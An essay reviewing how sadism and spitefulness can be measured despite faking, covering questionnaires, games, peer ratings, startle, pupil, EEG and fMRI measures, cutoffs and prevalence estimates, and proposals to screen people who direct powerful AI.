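With honest answers, a cutoff of 25 flags only Ruth. If everyone lowers their score by three points, Ruth falls below that cutoff, but a cutoff of 22 flags her again. In the last column, the average is also three points lower, but Ruth drops from first place to fourth, and the lower cutoff now flags Martin, who was almost entirely truthful. The correlation between honest and reported scores is only .47. The employer could not detect this from the average.

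People high in sadism can fake more than others without changing the ranking. If everyone halved the distance between their score and the scale's minimum, Ruth would take off ten points and Joan only one or two, but Ruth would still score higher. The order changes when a higher scorer takes off so many more points than a lower scorer that the difference exceeds the gap between their honest scores, which happens more easily when those scores are similar. Even a uniform halving makes the scale less reliable if it brings the true scores closer together while random error stays as large as before, as it may. A reliability of .78 would then fall to about .47.

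The students' answers suggest that people fake by very different amounts. The standard deviation of their antisocial scores grew from 0.54 to 0.72. If they had all lowered their scores by the same amount, it would have stayed the same, or shrunk as more of them reached the minimum. Some students must have lowered their answers far more than others, or ignored the instructions.

It is less clear whether people high in dark traits fake more. Some studies of job interviews have found that people with higher Dark Triad scores, who have more to hide, intend to fake more. But among the Serbian adults, those who scored higher in Machiavellianism when answering honestly exaggerated their cooperativeness less when faking. Dinić and Bošković had not expected this, and suggest that such people want to keep their image believable. Some sadistic people might admit to a few mild faults for the same reason.

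### What people admit, and what they don't see in themselves

Many people admit to unpleasant traits when they answer anonymously. On the SD4's sadism scale, 751 people averaged 16, while someone who strongly rejected every statement would score 7. Questionnaire answers also have some connection with behavior. The economist Dickinson found that people with dark traits behaved worse in experiments designed to resemble a workplace, and in Gordon and Birney's study spitefulness scores predicted paid destruction. People who lied throughout, or who knew nothing about themselves, would not produce such results.

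But accurate answers require insight as well as anonymity. Dolan (2024), in *Narcissists, psychopaths, and sadists often believe they are morally superior*, describes research in which people with higher Dark Tetrad scores tended to see themselves as morally better than average, even when the evidence suggested otherwise. People who deceive themselves this way aren't faking, and would give the same answers even if they were certain nobody could identify them.

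These people still got high scores, so they must have admitted to some dark traits while thinking well of themselves. Ruth may know that she enjoys humiliating Martin but think it is harmless fun or that he deserves it. She would then agree that she enjoys it but deny that she is cruel. Questionnaires should therefore ask what people enjoy and do, and leave out moral labels like "cruel". This helps when people have only partial insight into themselves, but it doesn't stop them from lying deliberately.

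### Lie scales, warnings and response times

The oldest remedy for faking is a social desirability scale, often called a lie scale. It asks about virtues that hardly anyone has, such as never having told a lie. Someone who claims many of them is probably exaggerating, so the tester can discard her answers or adjust her other scores.

These scales do respond to faking. The Serbian adults scored higher on impression management when they imagined applying for a job. But when they answered honestly, the more sadistic among them scored lower on it. Kind and cooperative people really have more of the virtues on the list, so a tester who treats high scores as lies may penalize the kindest candidates and judge a sadist who admits her faults to be honest. Adjusting sadism scores for impression management would also remove some real differences in sadism.

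In experiments on job interviews, warning people that someone will check their answers has barely changed their intentions to lie. Such warnings are more believable for facts that an employer can confirm with a phone call, such as a dismissal for bullying, than for whether the applicant enjoyed the bullying.

A computer can also record how long each answer takes. In theory, an honest person consults her own experience, while a faker works out what a good applicant would say, which may make some of the faker's answers unusually slow or fast. The tester compares each answer time with the person's usual speed and with other people's times. But a seven-item sadism scale gives only seven times per person, and kind people and practiced liars may both instantly reject a statement about hurting people. There seem to be no published results showing that response times can identify individual fakers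 on sadism or spitefulness scales.

### Choosing between two bad statements

In a forced-choice questionnaire, people choose between two statements that seem about equally desirable but measure different traits. A job applicant might have to decide whether "I enjoy seeing a rival humiliated" or "I deserve better treatment than most people" is more like her. She can't reject both, so it should be harder to tell which answer an employer would prefer.

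To score such choices, Drasgow and colleagues used a model that starts from the chance that a person would agree with each statement on its own. If these chances are *p* for the first statement and *q* for the second, then

P(choose the first) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

If Ruth has a 20 percent chance of agreeing with the humiliation statement and a 10 percent chance of agreeing with the other, she will choose the first about 69 percent of the time. For a much kinder person, with chances of 2 and 1 percent, the figure is 67 percent. A single pair therefore shows which statement fits a person better but little about whether either one fits. Estimating that requires combining many pairs, including some that involve desirable traits.

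The forced-choice format worked badly for sadism in the Air Force project. Sadism scores rose when people tried to look good, possibly because some of the alternatives looked even worse to an imagined employer. People also had to choose between statements that didn't describe them, and the reliability of the honest sadism scores was just .36. That gives a margin of error of nearly 1.6 standard deviations either way, so an employer could learn almost nothing about Ruth from an average score.

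Other forced-choice scales may do better. Valone and Meade (2024) point out in *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* that most research on reducing faking has dealt with ordinary traits. But sadism is an especially hard case, because a statement as undesirable as "I enjoy hurting people" must be paired with an equally undesirable one, and most people will find that neither is true of them.

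### Hiding each person's answer

People may be more honest if nobody can tell what their own answer means. In a randomized response survey, each of 500 managers could roll a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 says yes, anyone who rolls a 6 says no, and the rest say truthfully whether they have ever hurt a colleague for fun. If 5 percent have done so and everyone follows the rules, the share who say yes will be about

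1/6 + 4/6 × .05 = .20.

The researcher can calculate from the 20 percent of managers who say yes that 5 percent of all the managers have hurt someone for fun, without learning which ones. Only about one in five of those who say yes will have done so. König and colleagues used a randomized response method to estimate how many applicants exaggerate.

The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 managers, the 95 percent interval around the 5 percent estimate runs from about 0 to 10 percent, compared with roughly 3 to 7 percent if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. Some managers may also say no whatever they roll, because they don't want to say yes to such a question.

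In a list experiment, half the managers see four harmless statements and half see the same four plus one about hurting a colleague. Everyone reports only how many are true. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.05, about 5 percent have hurt a colleague. This method is easier to explain than the die method but even less precise. With 250 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

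Both methods can help researchers find out how common cruelty is among managers, but they can't help an employer decide about Ruth, because they encourage honesty by making it impossible to tell what she did.

### Are games safer?

Money games and laboratory tasks don't rely on people's descriptions of themselves, but a candidate who knows they are being tested can still appear kind by choosing not to destroy anything. In a joy-of-destruction game where players must spend money to hurt each other, the candidate also keeps more money by doing so.

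In a test of sadism, a sadistic candidate who behaves well gives up only a few minutes of pleasure. An employer can't prevent this kind of faking by paying candidates to do harm. Kind candidates would lose money by refusing, and selfish candidates would do harm for the payment, so a game designed to measure spite would no longer measure it.

Players already behave better when someone can see what they do, as the students in the Tilburg experiment did. A candidate for a powerful post would have much more to lose than those students. An employer could add a random draw so that a harmful outcome might be due to chance, as in the hidden version of that experiment. But if the draw concealed each candidate's choice from the employer, the game, like the die, would give only a group estimate. If the employer secretly recorded the choices, the game would work only until candidates found out.

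Disguised tasks have a similar weakness. Anyone can now read about the pill-bug experiment, and a candidate who recognizes the coffee grinder will choose the ice water. Harmful choices are therefore more informative than harmless ones. If Ruth understands the rules and repeatedly pays to hurt a stranger while she knows an employer is watching, that is a serious warning. If she does no harm, the reason may be kindness or only a wish to get the job.

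## Measures that do not rely on the person's own answers

An employer who doesn't trust Ruth's answers could ask her colleagues about her, look into her past, test her without telling her, or record how her body reacts to other people's pain. Clare_Diane, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, has sorted such methods by how easily a person could manipulate them. Her most promising candidates are physiological measures of brain activity, pupil size and the startle reflex. She expects less from references, eye tracking and games in which the kind choice is obvious. She warns that many of the physiological effects are quite small, so no single method seems useful by itself.

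### Asking colleagues

In a 360-degree review, an employee's managers, peers and subordinates all rate her. Their ratings don't depend on her honesty or self-insight, but they see what she does more clearly than why she does it. They may notice her smiling when a coworker stumbles in a meeting. But if she gives up a bonus to make his project fail, they may know only that it failed.

Clare_Diane at first dismissed these reviews, then accepted another commenter's point that they could be hard to manipulate in some circumstances. Two of her worries remain. Raters may leave out their worst criticisms if they think Ruth could identify and punish them. A charming narcissist can also attract devoted followers, whose praise hides other people's complaints.

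Suppose ten colleagues rate how often Ruth humiliates people, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Seven admirers answer 1 and three victims answer 5, for an average of 2.2. Martin gets eight 2s and two 3s, which also average 2.2. If Ruth's victims are frightened and answer 2 instead, her average falls to 1.3, and she looks kinder than Martin. The employer should look at the spread of the ratings as well as the average, and include people who have left the company and no longer depend on her. Anonymity is hard to guarantee when a manager has only three subordinates, because any specific complaint may reveal who made it.

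Raters can also lie for or against a candidate. A friend who writes a reference usually wants the candidate to get the job, much like the students whom Walker and MacCann asked to make a friend look good. Someone who wants to stop a candidate's promotion might falsely call her cruel. Specific incidents with dates and other witnesses are more useful than a numerical rating from either person.

### Records and covert tests

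Background checks look for past dismissals, lawsuits, convictions and lies on application forms. An applicant can't change these records by answering cleverly, though Clare_Diane notes that a skilled fraudster might get around a check, for example by stealing the identity of someone with a security clearance. Checks can also be expensive and still miss warning signs. She cites a paper claiming this happened with Edward Snowden's clearance, though that case involved leaked secrets, not cruelty.

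A background check usually looks for things other than sadism or spite. New Zealand's protective security rules, for example, require integrity, defined as honesty, trustworthiness and loyalty. A loyal and truthful sadist could meet all three requirements. Ruth could also have a clean record because her victims were too afraid to complain or her last employer paid them to keep quiet.

Some police forces gather new evidence through covert tests. They stage situations in which an officer doesn't know she is being tested, or can't easily tell which choice the testers want. A test for cruelty might use an actor who plays a nervous trainee and makes a mistake in front of the person being tested, who could then correct him in private or humiliate him in front of the team.

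The employer would learn little from a single test. Suppose Ruth would humiliate the trainee on one occasion in ten, and an ordinary manager on one in a hundred. One test would have a 10 percent chance of catching Ruth, and ten independent tests would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but an ordinary manager would have almost a 10 percent chance of failing at least one of the ten. Each test also needs an actor, a believable story and people who can keep a secret. If Ruth suspects that any trainee might be an actor, she may treat all of them well. That protects the trainees for now, but the employer does not learn how she will behave once nobody can test her.

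### Startle

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and electrodes near the eye can record how strongly the muscle contracts. People usually blink harder when they are looking at something unpleasant. Researchers call this increase aversive startle potentiation, and it tends to be weaker in psychopathic people.

*Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* describes two studies of Canadian students. Among the 160 students in the first study, those who scored higher on the SD4's sadism scale startled less overall (*r* = −.27). But men startled less than women and scored much higher on sadism, and the relationship was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for sex. Unpleasant pictures didn't strengthen the startle in this study, so the researchers couldn't measure potentiation.

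In the second study, 244 students saw sequences of eight pictures that grew steadily more unpleasant, grew more pleasant or stayed neutral. A 105-decibel burst of noise came during the last picture. This time the unpleasant pictures did strengthen the startle, but less in students with higher sadism scores on the VAST (*r* = −.21) and the SSIS (*r* = −.17). Both relationships remained after the researchers controlled for sex. The SD4's sadism scale, which had predicted startle in the first study, was almost unrelated to this strengthening (*r* = −.06). The researchers suggest that its milder items miss the more severe forms of sadism. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

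With a correlation of −.21, a guess that someone with below-average potentiation is in the upper half for sadism would be right only about 57 percent of the time. The correlation may also be weaker in an ordinary group, because the researchers recruited 92 of the students from the top and bottom fifths of sadism scores, and including so many extreme scorers tends to strengthen a correlation.

Psychopathy scores had similar correlations with startle potentiation (−.18 to −.20), so a weak response doesn't distinguish a sadist from someone who is merely callous. In theory, a sadist's pleasure at an unpleasant picture could weaken the startle. But pleasant pictures didn't produce a weaker startle than neutral ones in this study, which suggests that the procedure wouldn't detect pleasure very well.

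To pass such a test, Ruth would have to blink harder during the unpleasant pictures, which she might try to do by tensing the muscles around her eyes. The researchers discarded trials with too much muscle activity just before the noise. This would catch clumsy attempts, but the students in the study had no reason to fake their responses.

### Pupils and brain waves

Pupils normally widen when people see upsetting pictures. Clare_Diane finds this promising because the muscles that control pupil size are not under direct conscious control. She describes two studies but considers each too small to be useful on its own. One involved 82 men in British secure psychiatric hospitals. The 25 with the highest scores for the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy showed less widening in the first two seconds than the 27 with the lowest. The other involved 73 male prisoners and found weak correlations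 in the same direction between pupil size and "meanness", a part of psychopathy.

These studies concern psychopathy, and a sadist's pupils might react differently. Pupils also widen with excitement, so if Ruth enjoys a picture of someone in pain, her pupils could widen as much as those of someone it upsets. She might also be able to cheat by doing sums in her head, since mental effort widens the pupils and some people can change their pupil size this way. Clare_Diane thinks it very unlikely that anyone could do this fast enough, but people recognize a picture in well under a second, so Ruth might have time to start the sums before the two seconds are up.

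Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Camara, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in the empathic experience of pain*, showed 37 adults pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations. The painful pictures produced a larger brain response than the harmless ones between about half a second and one second after they appeared. The difference was smaller in people who scored higher on callousness (*r* = −.34). Only 36 people had trait scores, and the 95 percent interval runs from −.60 to −.02, so the true relationship could be strong or almost nonexistent.

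One of the empathy scales in the study comes much closer to measuring sadism, with items such as "It's funny to see people get humiliated". Camara and colleagues found no correlation between the brain responses and any of the empathy scales, including this one. The study was too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the evidence it does provide is about indifference rather than enjoyment.

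The researchers also trained computer programs to tell from a single brain response whether a person was looking at a painful picture or a harmless one. A program had to be right at least 56.25 percent of the time to beat chance reliably for one participant. The best version had a median accuracy of 56.1 percent, with individual results from 40 to 70 percent. A median above 50 percent may hint at a weak signal, but it came from the best of many versions. A program that can barely tell whether someone is looking at pain is unlikely to tell whether that person likes it, so an employer would need much stronger evidence than this.

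A weak response can also have causes other than a lack of feeling. *Brainwaves reveal two different biological roots for psychopathic behavior* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which meanness went with weaker emotional reactions to distressing images, while boldness changed how people directed their attention. A tired or distracted candidate might look callous because they aren't paying full attention.

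### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners while the men looked at pictures of injuries, such as a finger caught in a drawer. The men imagined the injury happening to themselves in some blocks and to someone else in others.

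Highly psychopathic men had a typical response when they imagined themselves in pain but an abnormal one when they imagined someone else in pain. Across the whole group, men with higher scores for the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion. The result also suggests that if Ruth's brain works like those of the highly psychopathic men, she could cheat by ignoring the instructions and imagining that the finger in the drawer is her own.

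Among the most psychopathic men, those same scores also predicted activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. This doesn't prove that these men enjoyed the pain, because reward regions also respond in ordinary people who dislike the victim. Earlier work found such activity in football fans who saw a rival team's supporters in pain, according to *Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity*, a study in which 19 Jewish men watched neo-Nazis and likable people receive painful injections. So a scan alone can't show whether Ruth enjoys suffering in general or just hates the person on the screen.

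The one direct comparison of sadists with other offenders found the opposite of what the psychopathy research found. In *Increased frontotemporal activation during pain observation in sexual sadism* (2012), eight sexual sadists had stronger amygdala responses to pictures of pain than seven other violent sexual offenders, and rated the pain as more severe. With 15 people, this could easily be chance, and sexual sadism is not everyday sadism. But the result makes sense, because a person has to notice someone's suffering to enjoy it. Using a missing reaction to pain as the sign of sadism could therefore overlook sadists and flag people who are only indifferent.

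The table shows the reactions to a stranger's pain that one might expect if all these findings proved correct. The column for the sadist is the most speculative.

| Measure | Ordinary person | Callous person | Sadistic person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra startle | Clear | Weak | Weak |
| Widening of the pupils | Clear | Weak | Perhaps clear, from excitement |
| Amygdala response | Clear | Weak | Perhaps unusually strong |
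| Reward regions | Quiet, unless they dislike the victim | Uncertain | Active |

Even the findings about psychopathy are inconsistent. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes one study in which the insula was more active than usual in psychopathic people when they saw others in pain, and another in which it was less active in people with stronger interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy.

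Structural brain scans have the advantage that a person can't alter them by thinking about something else. PsyPost reports that prisoners with high scores for sexual sadism had more gray matter in a region near the back and sides of the brain than two other groups of prisoners. But Clare_Diane rejects structural scans as a standalone test because she expects that most people they flagged would not have the trait.

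### Judging leaders from a distance

Heads of government are unlikely to agree to a brain scan, so some researchers rely on biographers, historians or political scientists to rate leaders' personalities. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann cite a study by Gallagher and Allen in which American presidents rated as more altruistic were less likely to use military force.

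Biographies sometimes contain evidence of enjoyment that no questionnaire could provide. Althaus and Baumann recount that Hitler had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed, and that according to his minister Albert Speer he "loved the film" and had it shown repeatedly. Hitler could have killed the plotters to keep power, but rewatching the film did not serve that purpose. However, this account depends on Speer's reliability, and Speer, who served 20 years in prison for his part in the regime, had reason to make Hitler look monstrous.

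Raters also know what the leaders went on to do. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that journalists and historians may see more signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. A correlation between rated cruelty and the number of deaths would then be partly circular. Raters could work from accounts of a leader's early life with the name and later career removed, but an expert would still recognize most famous people.

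Agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings are accurate, because two biographers who rely on the same memoirs can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Political bias is easier to detect than an error in a shared source, because a researcher can recruit a leader's supporters and opponents and report their ratings separately. If the supporters give an average of 1 for cruelty and the opponents give 5, the overall average of 3 matches neither group's opinion and probably doesn't describe the leader accurately.

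Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's "Goldwater rule" has told members not to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. The rule is named after Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate whom many American psychiatrists declared unfit for office in a 1964 survey published by the magazine *Fact*, without having examined him. Goldwater sued the magazine and won. The rule doesn't bind historians who rate a leader's traits, and such a rating is not a diagnosis, but historians too are working from a public image that the leader's staff may have spent years creating.

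### Inferring traits from text

A language model can estimate a person's traits from her emails, posts or speeches, and it can read far more of them than a biographer can. In the chat-room study by Nitschinsk and colleagues, sadism correlated with how much people trolled, which gives some reason to think that such text contains useful evidence.

The main difficulty with estimating sadism from people's writing is checking the estimates. Researchers often compare them with the writers' answers to a personality questionnaire, so a model can look accurate just by reproducing the questionnaire's mistakes. Suppose a model's estimates correlate at .40 with sadism scores, and the scores correlate at .30 with cruel conduct. If the model detects only what the questionnaire measures, its estimates should correlate with cruel conduct at .12 (.40 × .30). The correlation could be higher if the text reveals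 cruelty that the writers deny, but researchers would have to compare the estimates with conduct to find out.

A high accuracy percentage can also mislead. If 5 percent of writers are sadists, a model that labels nobody a sadist is right 95 percent of the time. With famous people, the model's estimate may depend more on journalists' opinions in its training data than on the speech being rated. Removing the name wouldn't help much if the model recognizes the speech.

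Ruth could defeat the method by having someone else, or another language model, rewrite everything she publishes. Her old private messages would be harder to clean up, and she wrote them before she had any reason to impress this employer. But reading them without her permission would seriously invade her privacy, and if she may choose which messages to hand over, she can leave out the cruel ones. Even text that nobody has altered can mislead without context, because a crime novelist writes about torture as part of the job and a cruel manager may send polite emails.

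### Combining methods

Because each method is weak, Clare_Diane proposes using several whose errors are uncorrelated. She compares this with epilepsy diagnosis, where EEG and fMRI together seem much more useful than either alone.

How much this helps depends on how far the measures overlap. If each of *k* measures correlates at *r* with cruel conduct and at *q* with each of the others, the best combination of them correlates with cruel conduct at

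R = √(*k* × *r*² / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *q*)).

Four measures might each correlate at .30 with cruel conduct. If their errors are independent, the measures have only cruelty in common, so they correlate with each other at just .30 × .30 = .09, and their combined score correlates with cruel conduct at .53. If they share many of the same errors and correlate with each other at .70, the combined score correlates with cruel conduct at only .34, hardly better than one measure alone.

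The errors are likely to be most similar in the people an employer worries about. If Ruth is a charming and determined liar, she can fake the questionnaire, behave well in the money game, win over her colleagues and choose friendly referees. Her deception will then make all four results wrong in the same direction. Researchers who calculated *q* from students with nothing to hide would not notice this, so they should also test the combination on people who are trying hard to beat it.

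Even a charming person has little control over their startle reflex, so the errors in physiological measures are probably more independent of the errors in other measures. But a measure must also predict cruelty. Suppose Ruth's employer has a questionnaire that correlates at .30 with cruel conduct and adds a physiological test that correlates at .10. Even if the two have independent errors, the combined correlation rises only to about .31. Reports from former subordinates might add more, because they describe how Ruth treated people when she had power over them and wasn't trying to pass a test.

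## Setting a cutoff and estimating how many people exceed it

Whichever measure an employer uses, someone has to choose the cutoff above which a score is too high. Sadism and spitefulness vary by degree, like height, and scores show no obvious gap between ordinary people and sadists. The number of people classified as sadists in a population therefore depends on the chosen cutoff.

Research on narcissism, another Dark Tetrad trait, shows how much the choice of cutoff can change an estimate. In 2010, Trull and colleagues published estimates of narcissistic personality disorder among 43,093 American adults. If a diagnosis requires five of nine symptoms, at least one of which causes problems socially or at work, 6.2 percent of the adults had the disorder. If only symptoms that cause distress or problems count toward the five, the same people's answers give a figure of 1.0 percent.

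### Where to draw the line

The simplest cutoff is a percentile, such as the top 5 percent of scores. This is useful for deciding whom to look at first, but it can't show how common sadism is, because it flags 5 percent of whatever group it is set in, however sadistic the members are.

An employer could instead flag everyone whose average answer reaches a certain level, such as 4 ("agree") on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of people who would reach each of three such cutoffs on the nine-item Assessment of Sadistic Personality. These percentages are estimates from skewed distributions with the same means and standard deviations as the Canadian students' and Spanish adults' scores.

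| Cutoff (possible totals 9 to 45) | Canadian students above it | Spanish adults above it |
|---|---|---|
| 27, an average answer of "neutral" | 8% | 3% |
| 30, roughly the students' top 5 percent | 5% | 1.6% |
| 36, an average answer of "agree" | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Moving the cutoff from "neutral" to "agree" reduces the number of people classified as sadists by about four-fifths in each group. An average answer of "agree" also means something different on each questionnaire, because some have blunter items than others.

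A third method bases the cutoff on harm. Suppose scores correlate at .30 with cruel conduct and both follow a bell curve. An employer who wants to flag people with at least twice the usual chance of being among the cruelest tenth would set the cutoff at 1.6 standard deviations above average, which about one person in 18 exceeds. To flag only people who are more likely than not to be in that group, the employer would need a cutoff 4.3 standard deviations above average, which only about one person in 100,000 would exceed. With the Canadian students' mean and standard deviation, that cutoff is a total score of 45, the highest possible.

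I think this is the best of the three methods, because the employer has to say what the cutoff is for. But it requires records of what people with different scores went on to do, and good enough records don't seem to exist for sadism and spitefulness.

*Reimagining malevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that methods like latent profile analysis could produce less arbitrary cutoffs. This technique groups people with similar patterns of scores, so it might separate people who are cruel and impulsive from people who are cruel and patient. Researchers still have to choose how many groups to look for, and the technique can divide a smooth but lopsided distribution into groups that don't exist. Since sadism scores are very lopsided, researchers should check that the same groups appear in new samples.

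Random error also inflates the number of people with extreme scores. If scores follow a bell curve and have a reliability of .75, about 2.3 percent of people will score at least two standard deviations above average, but only about 1.0 percent will have true scores that high. A researcher who counted high scorers would get more than twice the real number.

### What 37,000 people agreed with

The largest public set of answers comes from the D16, a 16-item questionnaire measuring the general Dark Factor (D). In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) started with 184 items about 12 dark traits and used a computer search to find smaller sets that measured D well. Eight of the D16's items are reverse-keyed.

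More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries completed the version in the public dataset. *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2024) used these data to study political views, not to estimate how many people are cruel. The percentages in the table are calculated from raw counts, without the available weights that adjust for each country's demographics.

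| What the answer implies | Strong answer | Milder answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch so that a disliked person gets two | 7.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% |
| Would not be very uncomfortable hurting people | 3.6% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Does not find it hard to see someone suffer | 3.8% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

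These figures don't mean that one person in six is a sadist. The statement about hell refers to "some people", so a respondent may be thinking of a war criminal or a violent former husband. The item comes from a scale of amoral attitudes caused by frustration, not from one of the sadism scales, and it doesn't measure enjoyment. A respondent who believes in hell would be accepting endless torment by agreeing, but an atheist would give up nothing. Many people probably read the statement as a figure of speech for being very angry.

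Judging by the table, many people who agreed with the statement about hell do not seem indifferent to hurting others. While 16.7% agreed with that statement, only 11.8% (third row) denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Even if everyone who denied this also agreed with the statement about hell, they would make up only about 71% of those who agreed with it. At least about 29% therefore did not deny that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

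The punch item is closer to the definition of spitefulness, but the share of people who agree with it depends heavily on who answers. Judging from the thresholds Marcus and colleagues calculated for the same item, only about 10 percent of their American students agreed with it, half the share in the D16 data. Most of those students were women, who score lower on spitefulness than men, but the sex difference is too small to explain the whole gap.

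Language may explain some of it, because people answered the D16 in many languages, and a phrase about going to hell with one's enemies may sound like an ordinary joke in one and a serious curse in another. *Measurement Invariance of the Short Dark Tetrad Across Cultures and Genders*, which compares German and American answers, notes that little was known about whether scores on that questionnaire are comparable across cultures. Tests of measurement invariance need several items, so they can't show whether answers to a single item are comparable.

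For comparison, the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey, asks people whether they take revenge for a serious wrong. In 2021, about 12 percent chose one of the three agreeing answers on a seven-point scale. That is a smaller share than agreed with the statement about hell, even though the revenge statement is milder. The panel covers only one country and uses a different scale, but its result is a reason not to assume that 16.7 percent holds for any general population.

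A single item can still show that more than a handful of people hold an attitude, and it can reveal changes if researchers ask it the same way every year. Answers to several items from the same person are more informative. Someone with a general wish to harm others should agree with the statements about both hell and the punch, but the separate percentages show only that somewhere between 0 and 16.7 percent of people agreed with both.

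### Who visits the website

The D16's developers also run a website where anyone can take the test and see their score. A visitor who averages 4 out of 5 is at about the 97th percentile, so about 3 percent of visitors score that high or higher.

This is not the percentage of visitors who are sadistic or spiteful. A person who gives the darkest possible answer to 12 of the items and the kindest possible answer to the four in the table above also averages exactly 4. Such a person would be extremely selfish and distrustful, but would reject every statement about wanting to hurt people or not minding their pain.

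The visitors also chose to take the test, and their only reward was their score. Moshagen and colleagues say international media coverage drew the early visitors. Some may have come because they had been called cruel, and others because they expected a flattering result. If 2 percent of the population would average 4 or more, and those people were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to take the test, they would make up about 3 percent of visitors. If they were less likely than everyone else to take it, a 3 percent share of visitors would mean that more than 3 percent of the population would average that high.

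News coverage also affected which countries participants came from. Danes made up 32 percent of one early sample, Belgians 22 percent of the next and Norwegians 19 percent of a later one. Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in "dark" personality across countries*, found that D varies between countries. Publicity in one country could therefore change the overall percentage above the cutoff even if nobody's personality changed.

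A huge sample doesn't reduce the error from self-selection. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* reports on a study that kept 1,791,542 people from 183 countries after quality checks. With so many people, the random error in a figure of 3 percent is less than 0.03 percentage points either way, but the error from self-selection could be a hundred times as large.

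### Careless answers and jokes

Some people click through a questionnaire without reading it. On a five-point item, a person who answers at random has a 40 percent chance of choosing "agree" or "strongly agree". If *c* is the share of people who answer this way, the share of careful people who agree is

(observed share − 0.40 × *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If 4 percent of people answer at random, and 40 percent of random answers count as agreement, they add 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points of agreement. Correcting for this lowers the 16.7 percent for the statement about hell only slightly, to (16.7 − 1.6) / 0.96 = 15.7 percent. But if only 3 percent of people had agreed with a blunter statement, the corrected figure would be (3 − 1.6) / 0.96, or about 1.5 percent. If 7.5 percent of people answered at random, random answers alone would account for the entire 3 percent.

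People who answer as a joke inflate the estimate more per person because they always choose the cruelest answer, while people who hide their cruelty lower it. The table adds 1 percent jokers to the sample, then has a third of the people who should agree with an item falsely deny it.

| Assumption | Observed 16.7% | Observed 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers carefully and honestly | 16.7% | 3.0% |
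| 4% answer at random | 15.7% | 1.5% |
| 4% answer at random and 1% joke | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| The same, and a third of those who should agree deny it | 22.3% | 0.6% |

More people deny the common attitude than falsely report it through carelessness or joking, so the true figure may well be above 16.7 percent. So few people hold the rare attitude that even if many of them deny it, a few careless respondents and jokers outnumber those who do. The most dangerous levels of sadism are presumably rare, so surveys may exaggerate how common they are even though most sadists understate their cruelty.

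Random answers affect a total score less than a single item. Someone who answers all 16 items of the D16 at random has only about a 3 in 1,000 chance of averaging 4 or more, so careless people make up almost none of the 3 percent of website visitors who score that high. People who answer as a joke could make up much more of it. If 1 percent of visitors chose the darkest answer to every item, they would account for a third of the high scorers. The site lets people ask the researchers to delete their answers, which should remove some of those who chose dark answers only to see the resulting score. Researchers could also check whether unusually many people average exactly 5, the highest possible score.

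When developing the questionnaire, Moshagen and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, always chose the same answer or took less than two seconds per item on average. These rules catch many careless people, but someone who picks cruel answers as a joke would usually pass, because they have to read the statements to know which answers are cruel.

A survey about eternal punishment by Clare_Diane and her co-authors shows how far such filters can change an estimate. One question was what share of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. In the unfiltered sample of 2,980 people from several countries, a quarter of the Chinese respondents answered 58 percent or more. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or badly contradicted themselves. Among the roughly 1,100 people who remained, a quarter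 of the Chinese respondents answered 10 percent or more.

The survey's main result hardly changed when the researchers removed the filters. To count toward that result, a person had to agree with a statement in favor of hell, choose "forever" from 11 possible durations and say that at least 1 percent of people deserved such punishment. If the first question had five possible answers, someone answering at random would meet the first two conditions less than 4 percent of the time (0.40 × 1/11). Requiring several consistent answers is therefore a good way to measure a rare attitude. However, "forever" was the last option on the list, so a person who always clicked the last option might have counted as a committed supporter of hell.

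Strict filters can also remove some of the people researchers want to count. In the noise-blast experiment, more sadistic students tended to be less conscientious, so they may also be more likely to skim a questionnaire and fail its attention checks. Researchers should publish their estimates with and without the filters, and report how many people each filter removed.

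## Screening people who might direct powerful AI

A wrong score could lead an employer to reject an applicant unjustly, or to promote a sadist who may put many people at risk. Althaus and Baumann nevertheless proposed in 2020 that psychologists develop "manipulation-proof" tests of malevolence, which they define as highly elevated Dark Tetrad traits. Institutions could then screen heads of government, chief executives and others with great influence. Supporters have since suggested testing civil servants and the staff of AI companies too.

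### The case for screening

Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had these traits, and millions of people died under each of them. Althaus and Baumann fear that advanced AI could let a similar ruler take control permanently, with nobody left to restrain his cruelty. Even without becoming a ruler, a malevolent person in charge of an AI project could do great harm by ignoring signs that a system is unsafe or by threatening rivals instead of bargaining with them.

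They also expect ordinary procedures to miss the most dangerous people. Psychiatrists mostly diagnose people who are in distress or in trouble with the law, and a cruel person with good self-control may be neither.

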